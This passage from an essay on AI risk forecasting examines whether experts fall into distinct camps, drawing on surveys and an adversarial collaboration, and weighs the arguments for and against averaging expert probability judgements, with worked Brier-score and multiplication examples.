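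Some of the correlation may come from who took part. About ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that supported the survey. Their average agreement was 1.57 that catastrophic risks are overstated and 1.29 that we can always turn AI off, while academics averaged 3.27 and 2.93. The gap between this small group and everyone else would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.15 between the two answers, compared with the 0.25 at which Field drew a link between two beliefs.

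Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But familiarity with one central concept correlated at only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Worry might also lead people to read about safety. Reading a short passage changed opinions little, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration remained sceptical after a median of 80 hours on the project.

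The strongest evidence for a real split comes from a different question, about how many actors will be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal (2026) report for the Council on Foreign Relations that 46% of foreign policy experts expected only a few actors to have this ability, while the other 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Few experts were in between.

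The evidence for two clusters is the nearly empty middle, because dividing any smooth range of opinion near its center would also give a split close to 46–54. But the two percentages add up to 100, so the summary must have counted the people in the middle on one side or the other, and it doesn't report how many there were.

Brandt and Segal infer that the split probably reflects two views of AI development, which would make it a disagreement about causal models. In one view, progress keeps depending on more data and computing power, so frontier AI stays expensive and few can build it. In the other, better algorithms or chips make it cheap enough for many to build. Part of the split could also be verbal. Some respondents may have taken "frontier" to mean the best AI of 2035, and others may have taken it to mean AI as good as today's best, which would be much easier to build by 2035.

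Other results look more like a continuum of views. In the adversarial collaboration, the closest members of the two groups nearly agreed, even though the organisers had recruited from opposite ends of the range. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) says that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. Two groups can therefore look like separate camps on a question about 2100 and much less so on one about 3000.

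There is better evidence for distinct causal models than for distinct groups of experts. An expert can think the compounding model 30% likely and the bottleneck model 70% likely, and so belong to neither group.

### Whether to combine the forecasts

Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argued against combining the judgements of climate experts who hold different models. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. If everyone in the adversarial collaboration had held their group's median, the average of 11 sceptics at 0.12% and 11 concerned participants at 20% would have been about 10%. With 20 sceptics and two concerned participants, it would have been about 2%, even with the same evidence about AI.

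Morgan adds that a combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement when experts use very different models. Organisers of most elicitations want to show the range of responsible opinion, so they include every major school of thought without trying to match each school's share of the field. This is a good way to choose a panel, but it leaves the panel's average without a clear meaning.

Morgan also says that analysts should definitely not combine experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model. Even multiplying two probabilities can produce an error. Of the two experts who both gave an explosion 8%, one multiplied 80% by 10% and the other multiplied 10% by 80%. If an analyst averages their answers at each step, both steps become 45% and the overall chance comes to about 20%, two and a half times what either expert believes. Averaging their final answers would have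 given the correct 8%.

There is also a good case for pooling. Clemen and Winkler (1999) write that the reason to consult several experts is to obtain as much information as possible, and an average uses some of what each one knows. When forecasts receive Brier scores, the average has a guaranteed advantage:

score of the average forecast = average of the experts' scores − variance of their forecasts

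The ten experts split evenly between 5% and 90%, so their pooled forecast is the average, 47.5%. If the explosion happens, the experts' scores average 0.456 and the pooled forecast scores 0.276, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.406 and 0.226. Someone who can't tell which group is right will do better on average with the pooled forecast than with an expert chosen at random.

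The guarantee has limited value. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so this pool is barely more informative than a coin toss, and the camp that turns out to be right scores far better than the pool. The advantage of pooling equals the variance of the forecasts, so pooling does not correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as the LEAP panel's general caution about AI capabilities.

Pooling makes most sense when experts share a model and differ only in their estimates, for example of how fast computing power will grow. When they hold different models, an analyst can work through the decision separately for each one and see whether the best choice changes. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a paper about restoring rivers, recommends this approach because large differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought. For example, one school may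 think chips limit AI research, while another thinks ideas do. An averaged probability would not show that restricting chips might slow an intelligence explosion if the first school is right and hardly matter if the second is.

Experts can also assign probabilities to the models themselves. Morgan describes a 1990s study to estimate the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde, in which health experts judged how likely each of several biological theories was to be correct. An AI study could ask each expert how likely research is to compound, fizzle, stay limited by the tasks AI can't do, or keep creating new work for people. Each expert would then have to say how seriously they take the others' models.

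Sometimes a decision does depend on a single number. If a government would restrict automated research only at 30% or above, the average of Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50%, which is 35%, would trigger the restriction. Inviting one more person who agreed with Erdil would lower the average to 30%, the minimum for a restriction.
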